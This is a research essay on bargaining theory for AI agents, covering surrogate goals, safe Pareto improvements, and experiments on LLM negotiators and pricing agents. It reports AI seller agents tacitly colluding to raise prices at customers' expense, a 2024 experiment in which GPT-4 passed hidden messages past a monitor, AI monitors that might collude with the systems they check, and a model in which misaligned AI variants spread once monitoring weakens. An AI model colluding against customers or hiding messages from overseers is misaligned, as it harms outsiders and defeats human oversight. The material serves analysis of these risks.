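A *surrogate goal* protects an agent against threats by giving a threatener something harmless to attack. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes such a goal as a "honeypot".

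Suppose B threatens to destroy 50 of A's units unless A pays. A's owner could modify A to mind losing a worthless file as much as losing 50 units. If B threatens to delete the file instead, A is as likely to pay as before. But if A refuses and B carries out the threat, A's owner loses nothing of value.

B needs a reason to switch targets, so deleting the file must cost it a little less than destroying the units. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) points out that a large difference weakens A's bargaining position. Let *T* be A's loss from a fully credible threat and *C* the cost to B of carrying it out. In the Nash bargaining solution, A pays (*T* − *C*)/2. Suppose *T* is 50. If destroying the units costs B 10, A pays 20. If deleting the file costs B 9, A pays 20.5, but if it costs nothing, A pays 25.

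The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda calls the required behaviour *concession equivalence*. The target must be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would be only slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. The target doesn't otherwise have to change its values.

This is hard to achieve when the two sides know different things. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that usually one side or the other won't know exactly how attractive each threat is. If A overestimates how much B loses by destroying the units, A may choose a surrogate that B has no reason to attack. If A underestimates that loss, A may choose a surrogate that B can attack with so little loss that B can demand more.

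### Renegotiation

In a third technique, the agents keep their original bargaining programs and add a step that takes effect only if bargaining breaks down. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands 50%. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B triggers the device.

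With *renegotiation programs*, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. When the talks fail, each program proposes that both agents attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, and since the proposals match, both agents do so. Someone may still lose everything in this conflict, but both agents prefer it to one with doomsday devices. If either agent lacks a renegotiation program, the other follows its original plan.

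### What it takes for demands to stay the same

Agents that expect a softer landing may write higher demands into their original programs. The transformation would then leave those demands unchanged, but the agents would have inflated them beforehand. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. To deal with it, the center distinguishes a safe Pareto improvement from the agents' *full strategy*, which also includes the programs to which they apply it. Its agenda gives provisional definitions of three conditions on a full strategy:

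- *Demand preservation*: the transformed programs make the same demands as the original ones.
- *Participation independence*: demands are preserved, and each agent makes the demands it would have made if its counterpart had not participated.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: demands are preserved, and each agent makes the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not participate.

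The lock-in game shows how much these conditions differ. Suppose both agents use renegotiation programs that give each of them 40 units after a clash. The table compares the results when expecting those 40 units leads neither agent, only A, or both agents to lock every time.

| Who locks more because of the fallback | Chance of a clash | Expected payoffs | Common gain | Transfer to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
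| Nobody (no fallback exists) | 11% | 46.7, 46.7 | – | – |
| Neither | 11% | 48.9, 48.9 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Only A | 33% | 53.3, 40 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Both | 100% | 40, 40 | −6.7 | 0 |

The agents use the same technique in the last three rows. If neither agent anticipates it, its only effect is to reduce the losses from conflict. If only A anticipates it, its only effect is to add leverage. If both anticipate it, it is wasteful.

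Demand preservation holds in all three cases because the renegotiation step never changes whether a program locks. This property ensures only that the technique itself doesn't raise or lower demands, so the agents' earlier choice of programs can still undo the benefit.

Participation independence also holds in all three, provided that the agents choose their programs without seeing whether the other will renegotiate. This property guarantees that an agent doesn't weaken its position by participating. When A always locks, B gets 40 if it participates. If B refuses, it gets 40 by giving in and 20 by locking. B therefore has no reason to refuse, even though it would have expected 46.7 if nobody had offered a fallback.

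Only the case in which neither agent locks more often satisfies foreknowledge independence. An agent that would lock one time in three if it expected no fallback must lock at the same rate when it expects one. Keeping to that rate also protects bargaining with outsiders. If A always locks and meets a counterpart that locks one time in three and won't renegotiate, they clash one time in three instead of one in nine, and each clash leaves them with only 20 units.

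Foreknowledge independence is a difficult condition because it refers to what an agent would have done with a belief it never held. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it has no precise argument yet that counterparts would insist on this condition, although some researchers consider it important. The Center also wants to find out what developers would have to do differently to satisfy the condition.

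### When each agent prefers to renegotiate

All agents gain if they all apply a safe Pareto improvement to the same programs, but each still needs its own reason to do so. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that submit programs simultaneously. Each program can read the other, and each agent maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs about what the other will submit. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the agents can end up in conflict.

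Suppose A adds a renegotiation step to the program it was going to submit. If B's program proposes the same improvement, A does at least as well as before. If not, A's program acts as it would have without the step, so A can lose only if B treats A worse for having the step. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume A is certain that B won't, and consider it implausible that B would respond differently to a program that doesn't act differently towards B. Under this assumption, and if agents choose to renegotiate when otherwise indifferent, each agent always prefers some renegotiation program.

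The assumption could fail if agents judge each other by crude signs. B might bargain harder against anyone who uses renegotiation at all, perhaps because it fears that others would exploit a more discriminating policy. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this as an open objection. But it also argues that an agent can offer its fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder because of it, so a counterpart that did would lose the benefit.

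A second problem is that the agents have to propose the same improvement, and each may prefer a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *selection problem*. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. In their example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Both get 0 if they don't meet, which is what happens if each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot.

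Each assistant can then name its favourite outcome and every outcome that is no better for either principal than that favourite. Both sets include slot 3, so the principals meet then. Neither assistant gives up its chance at its favourite slot, because it would still get that slot if the other's set included it.

DiGiovanni and colleagues further assume that counterparts won't punish such additions, and prove that agents will then prefer programs that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. An agent's minimum is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling example, the minimum is 1 for each principal. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents don't always have an incentive to go beyond this minimum.

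In the lock-in game the minimum is 40, which is the fallback in the table. An agent gets 40 by giving in to a locked counterpart, so a higher fallback would reward it for refusing. But a fallback of 40 doesn't penalise refusal either, so locking no longer had a downside.

The proof takes the agents' beliefs as given, so it does not show whether the prospect of renegotiation makes agents expect tougher opponents. When both always lock, each correctly expects the other to do so and prefers 40 units to 20, so the result holds even though both would have done better without a fallback.

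Some of the other assumptions may also matter. In unpublished work, the Center on Long-Term Risk found that the main argument doesn't seem to require simultaneous commitments, but it hasn't yet checked this carefully. The agents must also be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. The center also wants to rework the set-based procedure, which offers the minimum unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional looks like an easy fix, but the center has not confirmed this formally.

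### Better than which default?

Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda restates. A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than a particular default, but an agent may have options other than the default and its improved version.

In the desert example, each parliament by default tells its commission to play the original game as well as it can. One parliament could instead order its commission to send the army and demand the desert whatever happens. If the other country learns of this in time and backs down, the first country gets 2. The safe Pareto improvement guarantees a country only that it will do at least as well as it would have by default, when it might have got 1 or 0. That guarantee alone is therefore not enough reason to choose the safe Pareto improvement over the hard commitment.

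One reply is to look for a transformation that improves on any program an agent might choose, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do. A parliament that favours the hard commitment could keep it and add a renegotiation step that applies if both countries have made one. The default then has no special role, but the reply depends on the assumption that nobody will punish renegotiation.

### Promises that others can check

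A party can pay its delegates to bargain as if a breakdown were worse than it is, but this works only if the other side can tell what the delegates really care about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this takes a great deal of insight into how the delegates decide, and that it seems infeasible when people make the decisions themselves. They study promises that others can check afterwards by looking at what happened.

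The simplest safe Pareto improvement is a promise not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice is a contract lawyer who would normally hide loopholes in the small print, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which is less flexible. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more complex contract. Whatever the two then demand, each one's payoff is exactly 1 higher than before, so their incentives to demand more or less stay the same. Only Alice has to promise anything.

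Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose *token games*. The players write down moves that have no effect in themselves, reveal them at the same time, and then carry out whatever they had agreed to do for that combination of moves. In their example, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. By default, each claims the disputed part either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. The payoffs are 2 each if both make announcements, 5 and 0 if only one sends its navy, and −10 each if both do.

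The countries can do better because some outcomes that they would never reach by default are worth more in total. With a suitable agreement, the payoffs in the token game are 3.2 each, 5 and 2, or −4 each. Each default payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so no country gets less. The strategic structure is the same as in the original game, so the countries should play the token game the same way. Two naval moves in the token game still lead to a coin toss between war and joint control, however.

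Token games can't help in the lock-in game. They have to convert each agent's payoffs by a single straight-line formula, or the incentives would change. Every outcome except a clash already uses all 100 units, so neither agent can gain without the other losing, and each agent's payoffs of 40, 50 and 60 must stay as they are. A straight-line formula that leaves two values unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so a clash would still give each agent 20.

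An improvement does exist in the lock-in game if both agents can prove what they would have done by default. They can then agree to replace a clash, and no other outcome, with something better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this works whenever some default outcome is inefficient. The proof is a demanding requirement, but they suggest it can be met when, for instance, a player is known to copy a public figure's strategy.

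*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), a newer paper by the same researchers, adds payments to token games. Payments between A and B wouldn't solve the lock-in game, because they can't raise a total that is already at its maximum, but payments to an outsider can solve it. A and B could agree always to use all 100 units. If both choose "lock" in the token game, each keeps 20 and they pay the other 60 to an outside bettor, having sold the right to this payment in advance.

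If the bettor expects both to lock one time in nine, the right is worth 60/9, or about 6.7 units. A and B split the price, which adds 3.3 units to each agent's payoff in every outcome and so leaves the incentive to lock unchanged. Each agent now expects 50 units, so the bettor's money offsets the entire loss from clashes. The bettor may lose on the deal, so the scheme is a safe improvement only for the two agents.

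If A and B could make other commitments before the sale, they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that A and B make no other commitments beforehand, that the bettor can't influence play, and that the price stays hidden until the game is over, for example by being held in escrow.

### Does leverage stay the same?

The claim that a safe Pareto improvement leaves leverage unchanged is reasonably accurate for the technique itself, with a small exception for surrogate goals that are easier to attack. It holds for the strategy around the technique only if the agents would have made the same demands without it. In the lock-in game, A gained 6.7 units at B's expense just because A expected the fallback and B did not.

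Leverage can also affect which improvement the agents adopt. In a lopsided version of Chicken that Sauerberg and Oesterheld analyse, the best token game with payments raises the first player's payoff in three of the four outcomes and leaves the second player's unchanged. A different technique might have given the second player a share of the gain. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, payments made improvements available much more often, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one.

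A surrogate goal may affect decisions made long before any negotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Oesterheld's example of someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. That person might make many decisions differently in the meantime because the AI will have a surrogate goal, including decisions about how to train it. The surrogate goal would then have already changed their bargaining position, and checking the AI's final instructions would not reveal this.

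Adopting a surrogate goal before setting demands could help keep those demands moderate, because the agent would already have something to lose from threats against the goal. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that later threats will target something it doesn't yet care about, can be reckless. The center thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

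## When leverage is good and easier agreement is harmful

A safe Pareto improvement leaves every bargainer at least as well off, but it doesn't guarantee this for anyone else. This matters because the case for favouring skills that make conflict rarer or milder over skills that add leverage rests on two assumptions, both of which have important exceptions: that reducing conflict is good, and that adding leverage is neutral or bad.

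### An agreement that a third party pays for

Suppose a student group, C, may run its own jobs on any computing time that A and B leave idle. If the talks fail, C completes work worth 70 units to it. If A and B agree, they use the whole cluster and C gets nothing.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks fail | 20 | 20 | 70 | 110 |
| A and B agree | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

In the earlier table of skills, cutting the chance of failure from 20% to 10% raised each of the two agents' expected payoffs by 3 units and transferred nothing between them, so it counted as purely cost-cutting. Here the same skill also makes C lose 7 units, so the three together lose 1 unit.

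C could offer to pay A and B to stay apart. It would have to give each of them more than 30 units, leaving it with less than 10 of its 70. Being better able to agree therefore gives A and B leverage over C, even though neither gains leverage over the other.

Dafoe and colleagues discuss such harms under the heading of exclusion. For example, reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust each other, and a country that becomes more united may become more dangerous to its rivals. Groups can also work together to take value from the rest of society without producing additional value.

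Collusion is a related problem, in which cooperation undermines useful competition. Dafoe and colleagues point out that competition rewards effort, brings out private information and helps put resources where they are most useful. When two students share answers in an exam, both gain, but their marks no longer measure what each of them knows.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Traditional definitions also require the cooperation to be secret and to come at someone else's expense. The paper's definition includes AI systems that have no conflicting interests to overcome but work together on something people don't want. The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches its students that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion.

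A LessWrong post, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, goes further and argues that whether something counts as collusion depends on whose side one takes. If one AI tries to break into a data centre and a second AI reports it to a human auditor, the first could complain that the second had colluded with the auditor against it. Some commenters reply that collusion means a secret agreement. That definition would include friends planning a surprise party, and it would exclude a recent case in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board, because a report on the incident found that they rarely seemed to want to evade human detection.

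One can measure C's loss without deciding whether A and B "colluded", so the dispute over that word matters less than it may seem. Deciding whether they wronged C is harder than measuring the loss.

### AI sellers and their customers

Markets provide the best evidence that AI agents can do well together at others' expense. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four AI sellers in a simulated market for 200 periods. Each tried to maximise its long-run profit. They could see each other's past prices but not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination. Each unit cost 1.00 to produce, the competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05.

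When all four sellers ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.91. Compared with the competitive outcome, the sellers together gained 0.38 per period, while customers lost about 0.52 in consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay), roughly 1.4 times the sellers' gain.

Customers can still do badly when sellers coordinate poorly. Four sellers running on GPT-5 nano never settled on a price, and their average price drifted up to 2.62. They earned less than competitive sellers would have, and customers fared about as badly as under a cartel.

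How sellers divide their profits can also mislead an observer. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek models, Lee attributes the high prices mainly to Gemini, which started highest and stopped cutting its price while it was still high. The DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and earned more, so someone who looked only at the sellers would conclude that DeepSeek had the leverage and that Gemini was the more accommodating partner.

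These results come from each provider's cheapest model, run with a single prompt and reasoning at its lowest setting. They also reflect what agents tend to do more than how skilled they are. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing skill. Optimising the agents' prompts made them better at coordinating, which was bad for customers because the agents' tacit collusion became more stable. The strategies also carried over to markets that the agents had not seen.

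How a seller sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could sustain high prices when they set a price every period using a full market history, including rivals' prices. Agents that updated their pricing only at intervals, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling the high prices collusion because the word has a specific legal meaning.

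The problem also occurs outside simulations. Hammond and colleagues report a study of German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing software in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competing stations. According to Lee, margins in the two-station markets rose only after both stations had adopted the software.

The third party may also be a human overseer. Many proposals for keeping AI safe have one AI check another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these may fail if the two AIs learn to work together. In a 2024 experiment they describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time, and weaker models did so less often. An overseer would want some agreements between AI systems to be harder to reach.

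### Leverage in the hands of a weaker party

Leverage can also protect the party that gains it. Suppose that A would keep 40 units if talks failed and B would keep nothing. If they split the gain from agreement evenly, A gets 70 and B gets 30. The table shows what happens when one party's fallback improves by 40 units and talks still fail 20% of the time.

| Who gains the better fallback | Split | Expected payoffs (A, B) | Common gain | Transfer |
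|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70/30 | 64, 24 | – | – |
| B, the weaker agent | 50/50 | 48, 48 | 4 | 20 to B |
| A, the stronger agent | 90/10 | 88, 8 | 4 | 20 to A |

The common gain and the size of the transfer are the same in both cases, so the fallback counts as a leverage skill under the working measures, whoever gets it. But it produces an even split in one case and leaves B with almost nothing in the other.

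Leverage can also deter attacks. Dafoe and colleagues argue that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction because nuclear-armed leaders have restrained their aggression towards each other. That restraint is a benefit, although a single failure of deterrence could outweigh it. Social norms likewise depend on someone's ability to punish people who break them.

Leverage over colluding agents can protect people left out of their agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares two ways of governing AI sellers that would otherwise divide a market between them. Lee reports that a prompt forbidding collusion did not reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

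The same kind of power can hold a cartel together. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which an agent with poorer market data cannot reliably tell when its partner has cut prices, so it can't credibly threaten to retaliate and collusion becomes harder to sustain. Lee's sellers seem to have needed such threats less. Once prices had settled, when a rival newly undercut a Claude or Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next period only about one time in five, and the high prices often lasted anyway.

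Leverage that protects some people can also harm others. An AI assistant that immediately switches its user to a better supplier gives that user leverage over companies. But Hammond and colleagues warn that if many assistants moved their users' deposits at the same time, they could cause a bank run.

### Human leverage over AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, makes leverage a condition of good outcomes for people. *Mutualism* is a biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Some economists and technologists hope that humans and AI will go on needing each other, so that both keep gaining whatever the AI cares about. Mohseni argues against this hope from four premises:

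- Mutualism lasts only while humans are better off than they were before AI.
- They are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI, or if the AI is sufficiently *aligned* with them, which here means that it gives enough weight to human welfare.
- As AI becomes more capable, humans lose that leverage.
- AI stays aligned only while misaligned variants reliably suffer some loss, such as when monitors penalise them or developers retire them.

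If the leverage disappears, mutualism has to rest on alignment, and alignment has to rest on sanctions.

Part of Mohseni's definition of mutualism is that people are better off than they were before AI. This benchmark differs from the disagreement point, which is how people would fare if bargaining failed. Bargaining protects them only from doing worse than the disagreement point, and a failure could cost them things they had before AI existed. They might therefore accept a peaceful and efficient agreement that leaves them worse off than if they had never met the AI.

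Mohseni models humans and AI dividing a fixed stock of resources, and concludes that humans need leverage or alignment. In the model, if AI makes resources in human hands four times as productive, humans need a quarter of the resources to live as well as before. But an AI that cares nothing for humans will give up no more than it would lose without an agreement, which is the output that depends on human help plus any damage humans could inflict.

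If the AI would lose 40% of its output without human help, it still comes out ahead after leaving humans the quarter of output they need. If it would lose only 10%, it will leave them that share only if humans could also destroy more than 15% of its potential output. Strong dependence does not guarantee humans a good deal, because an AI with enough bargaining power may give them only what it must to keep them working. An AI that stays on good terms only because humans could damage it would be better off without them, so Mohseni doesn't count that relationship as mutualism.

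The loss of human leverage is an assumption, which Mohseni supports by noting that AI able to do all human work, together with robots able to make its chips, would no longer need people. Human threats would also weaken relative to what the AI can produce. If the fixed amount that humans can destroy falls from 30% to 15% of that output, they can no longer secure their quarter by threats alone. But the assumption could be wrong, for instance if new tasks for people keep appearing.

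The premise about sanctions comes from a model of competing AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave 10% of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40% of their resources, misaligned variants lose 20% on average and die out. If monitors catch only one in five, the average loss is 8%, and the misaligned variants spread. If the monitors come from the same AI population, monitoring gets worse as misalignment spreads. With the same figures, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than half of the population.

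Once an AI no longer needs or fears humans, it must give human welfare a weight of at least *κx*/(*κx* + *b*), where *κ* is the AI's output per unit of resources, *x* is the share humans need and *b* is their payoff before AI. In the example, *x* is 0.25 and *b* is about 0.63, so the minimum weight is about 0.28 when *κ* is 1 and 0.98 when *κ* is 100. Mohseni warns that these numbers depend on the units. The conclusion that alignment must become nearly perfect also assumes that the AI's demand for resources keeps growing relative to what humans gain from them.

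One objection is that an AI that doesn't need people could leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that humans would then keep what they had, but adds that an AI could harm them without a war by outbidding them for land and energy. Another objection is that growth will make people very cheap to support. Mohseni thinks an indifferent AI would still have no reason to support them. Laws could give it a reason only if it would lose enough by breaking them, or if whoever enforced them cared about people.

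The argument is stronger as a warning about what bargaining can guarantee than as a forecast, because the forecast depends on how dependence and appetites develop. It still challenges the idea that reducing losses from conflict is good. Mohseni recommends preserving humans' ability to impose losses on AI if bargaining fails. A skill that let AI systems lose little when bargaining with humans breaks down would reduce waste, but it would also weaken that protection. In the model, a skill that reduced only humans' losses would never lower their share. Whether reducing losses from conflict helps people therefore depends partly on whose losses shrink.

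### What it costs to repair the judgement

Counting everyone an agreement affects correctly identifies the harm to C and to the sellers' customers, but it also changes what conflict means. Conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than some available agreement. C prefers the breakdown to the agreement between A and B, so if C counts as a party, that agreement no longer makes the breakdown a conflict.

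Researchers would also need to model the outsiders, not only the bargainers. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of changing a game to reduce collusion, but Hammond and colleagues note that this work covers only toy games.

Someone must then decide whose welfare counts. Hammond and colleagues define welfare as an overall measure of how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, and say that they do not mean wellbeing. On that definition, an AI's goals could count even if the AI feels nothing, and human threats against it would themselves reduce welfare. It may also be unclear how many agents there are. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that developers can copy and branch agents, which leaves no obvious boundary around a single agent. If A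 runs as ten copies, a simple sum might count its gain once or ten times.

We also cannot assume that an agent that cooperates well will look after outsiders. Perrault and Wilder explain that an agent may help another because it values the other's success, or only because doing so serves its own goals. They tested frontier models in a simulated economy and found that different models cooperated for substantially different reasons. Reframing the task could also change a model's behaviour dramatically.

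Leverage needs a different fix, which is to judge it by who gains it. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a parent who can physically stop a child from running into the road. Judging leverage this way fits common sense, but the label then describes the holder instead of the skill, and researchers who publish a method seldom control who uses it. Even "human leverage" is too broad. Mohseni finds that if an AI can buy what it needs from several identical groups, competition between them leaves each with only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal. Control over chips would mainly protect the group that held it, and everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

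A simpler rule would be to favour leverage that equalises bargaining positions over leverage that concentrates power. This rule separates the two fallbacks in the table without requiring a judgement of anyone's character. But agents that are equal in one negotiation may be very unequal outside it, and B could be a rich company or an extortionist. Equalising leverage can also destroy value. In the lock-in game, A's power to commit only transferred value between the agents, but giving B the same power led to waste.

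### How much depends on who deserves what

Suppose A and B are sellers and C stands for their customers. Under competition, A, B and C get 20, 20 and 70 units, and under price-fixing they get 50, 50 and 0. These payoffs are the same as in the computing cluster example, so adding them up can't distinguish the two cases. Many people would still judge the cases differently, because the owners are entitled to use their own cluster, whereas the law in many places entitles customers to competition between sellers.

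Researchers can still judge many cases without a theory of who is entitled to what, by asking whether outsiders gain or lose when the bargainers fail to agree. Wars usually harm people who had no part in the negotiations, so a skill that prevents wars without weakening anyone's defences is good on almost any view. A skill that prevents price wars needs a much stronger justification, because price wars usually help customers.

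Judging whether leverage is good requires some view about distribution, but a modest one is enough. Suppose an extra unit is worth less to an agent that already has many, so that the value of a payoff is its square root. The combined expected value in the fallback example is then 12.3 at the start, 13.8 if B gets the better fallback, and 11.9 if A does. This ranking gives priority to the agent with less and does not consider how either agent got what it has.

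Another modest standard is the position people were in before AI. Mohseni uses this benchmark only to test the hope for mutualism and does not claim that it is fair. It would protect large existing fortunes as firmly as basic needs. A funder who adopts no such standard can still support work that prevents wars, but has no grounds for preferring to improve the weaker agent's fallback over the stronger agent's.

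## What experiments with AI negotiators show

Most of the judgements so far about particular skills rest on theory and invented payoffs. Experiments with language models can test whether, in practice, the value that bargainers create together through frequent, quick and well-designed agreements varies separately from the share that one side captures. If the two always rose together, developers could not make agents better at creating value without also making them better at taking it.

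### A supply contract with a theoretical benchmark

The most detailed evidence comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), in which language models play a buyer and a seller negotiating a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for $60, but only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing without a deal. Each round of delay multiplies a side's payoff by a factor between 0.4 and 0.9, where a lower factor means a less patient agent. The researchers told both sides these factors.

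Theory predicts what fully rational players would do in this game, so Liang and Xu could compare the models with that prediction as well as with each other. They tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (the Qwen models), in 9,840 negotiations. The table shows results from the main part of the study, in which each model bargained against a copy of itself.

| Tier | Talks that ended in agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | Share after delay costs | Deals that lost money for one side |
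|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Liang and Xu conclude that a model's capability determines how much value it creates in a negotiation. This holds if a deal keeps its full value however long it takes. If delay reduces that value, stronger and weaker models do almost equally well, because the stronger ones bargained for longer. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, while rational players would have needed 1.25, and the delay lost them between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on their patience. Liang and Xu treat these discounted figures as a stress test, since a round between two machines takes only seconds. How much a stronger model saves its owner therefore depends on how much value is really lost by waiting, for instance when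 a person has to approve each step.

Conflict in the strict sense was rare. The models missed 4.6% of the possible surplus, not counting losses from delay. Failed talks accounted for 1.1 percentage points of this, and poorly chosen terms for 2.9.

The last column of the table counts deals that one side had instructions to refuse because it could expect to lose money. These deals were most common with two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini was involved in such deals 36% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 20%, compared with 3% for the third baseline model, which does reason. A study that recorded only the rate of agreement would have counted all of these deals as successes.

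### Who captures the surplus

Capability was a poor predictor of which side gained when models came from different providers. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu then had the three providers' flagship models bargain with each other as both buyer and seller. The table combines those results with the flagships' results against their own copies.

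| Buyer's share of the surplus | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro buys | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max buys | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Liang and Xu stress that a model's advantage depends on its counterpart, noting that Gemini-3-Pro splits the surplus about evenly with itself but averages 67% when it buys from the other two models. The pattern in the full grid seems simpler. Qwen3-Max gets the largest share of any buyer, whichever model is selling, and the smallest share of any seller, whichever model is buying. Gemini's average as a buyer beats Qwen's 60% only because these averages exclude self-play, so Gemini's includes buying from Qwen and Qwen's doesn't. With all three sellers included, Qwen averages 71% and Gemini 62%. Tests that use different roles or counterparts could therefore rank the same models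 in opposite orders.

The total surplus varied less than how it was split. The flagship models reached agreement in all 1,440 negotiations across providers, and captured over 98% of the possible surplus when GPT-5.2 or Gemini sold to Qwen. When Qwen was the seller, they captured 92% with GPT-5.2 as the buyer and 94% with Gemini. Qwen's weakness as a seller thus reduced the total a little, but Qwen bore the loss, and its buyers still got more than they did from any other seller. Liang and Xu don't know what causes these differences between providers, which could come from training data, safety tuning or something else.

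The stronger model did take more when both models came from the same provider. The next table shows the results of Liang and Xu pairing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 62% |

Upgrading only one side's model moved the split 7 to 10 points in that side's favour. It had less effect on the total gains, which averaged 96.8% of the possible surplus in mixed pairs and 96.1% in matched pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Part of GPT-5.2's advantage as a seller came from holding out 0.43 rounds longer, which reduces both sides' payoffs by about 4% if each round multiplies them by 0.9.

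Upgrading both sides from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 created some value. GPT-5.2 achieved 98.2% of the possible surplus against itself, which implies about 94% for GPT-5-mini. But the buyer's share of the surplus achieved fell from 42% to 38%, so a buyer would have received roughly 37% of the possible surplus instead of 39%. Even a general improvement shared by both sides can leave one of them slightly worse off.

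Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar advantage with real goods. In December 2025, Claude models traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees for a week without consulting them. In two of four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of getting the then-leading Opus 4.5 or the much smaller Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12.

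These price differences only move money between buyer and seller. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each, which is harder to classify. Some of these extra deals might not have happened otherwise, and others might have gone to Haiku agents. Items offered by Opus were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The employees hardly noticed any disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Anthropic describes the project as a pilot with volunteers, and the market was not especially adversarial. The ratings still suggest that user complaints would be a poor way to detect a gap in leverage.

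*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, replaces the second model with a scripted counterpart whose hidden limits and habits the researchers know. Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations over a single price. Any price both sides can accept creates the same total value, so the rate of agreement measures how much value the agent helps create, and its share measures how much it captures.

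When a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models reached one at least 95% of the time. Their shares of the surplus in those deals ranged from 52% to 72%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached a deal in about 99% of these cases, but GPT-5.4 took 54% of the surplus and Opus 4.6 took 70%. Among their successors, the share rose to 61% for GPT-5.5 and fell to 67% for Opus 4.7.

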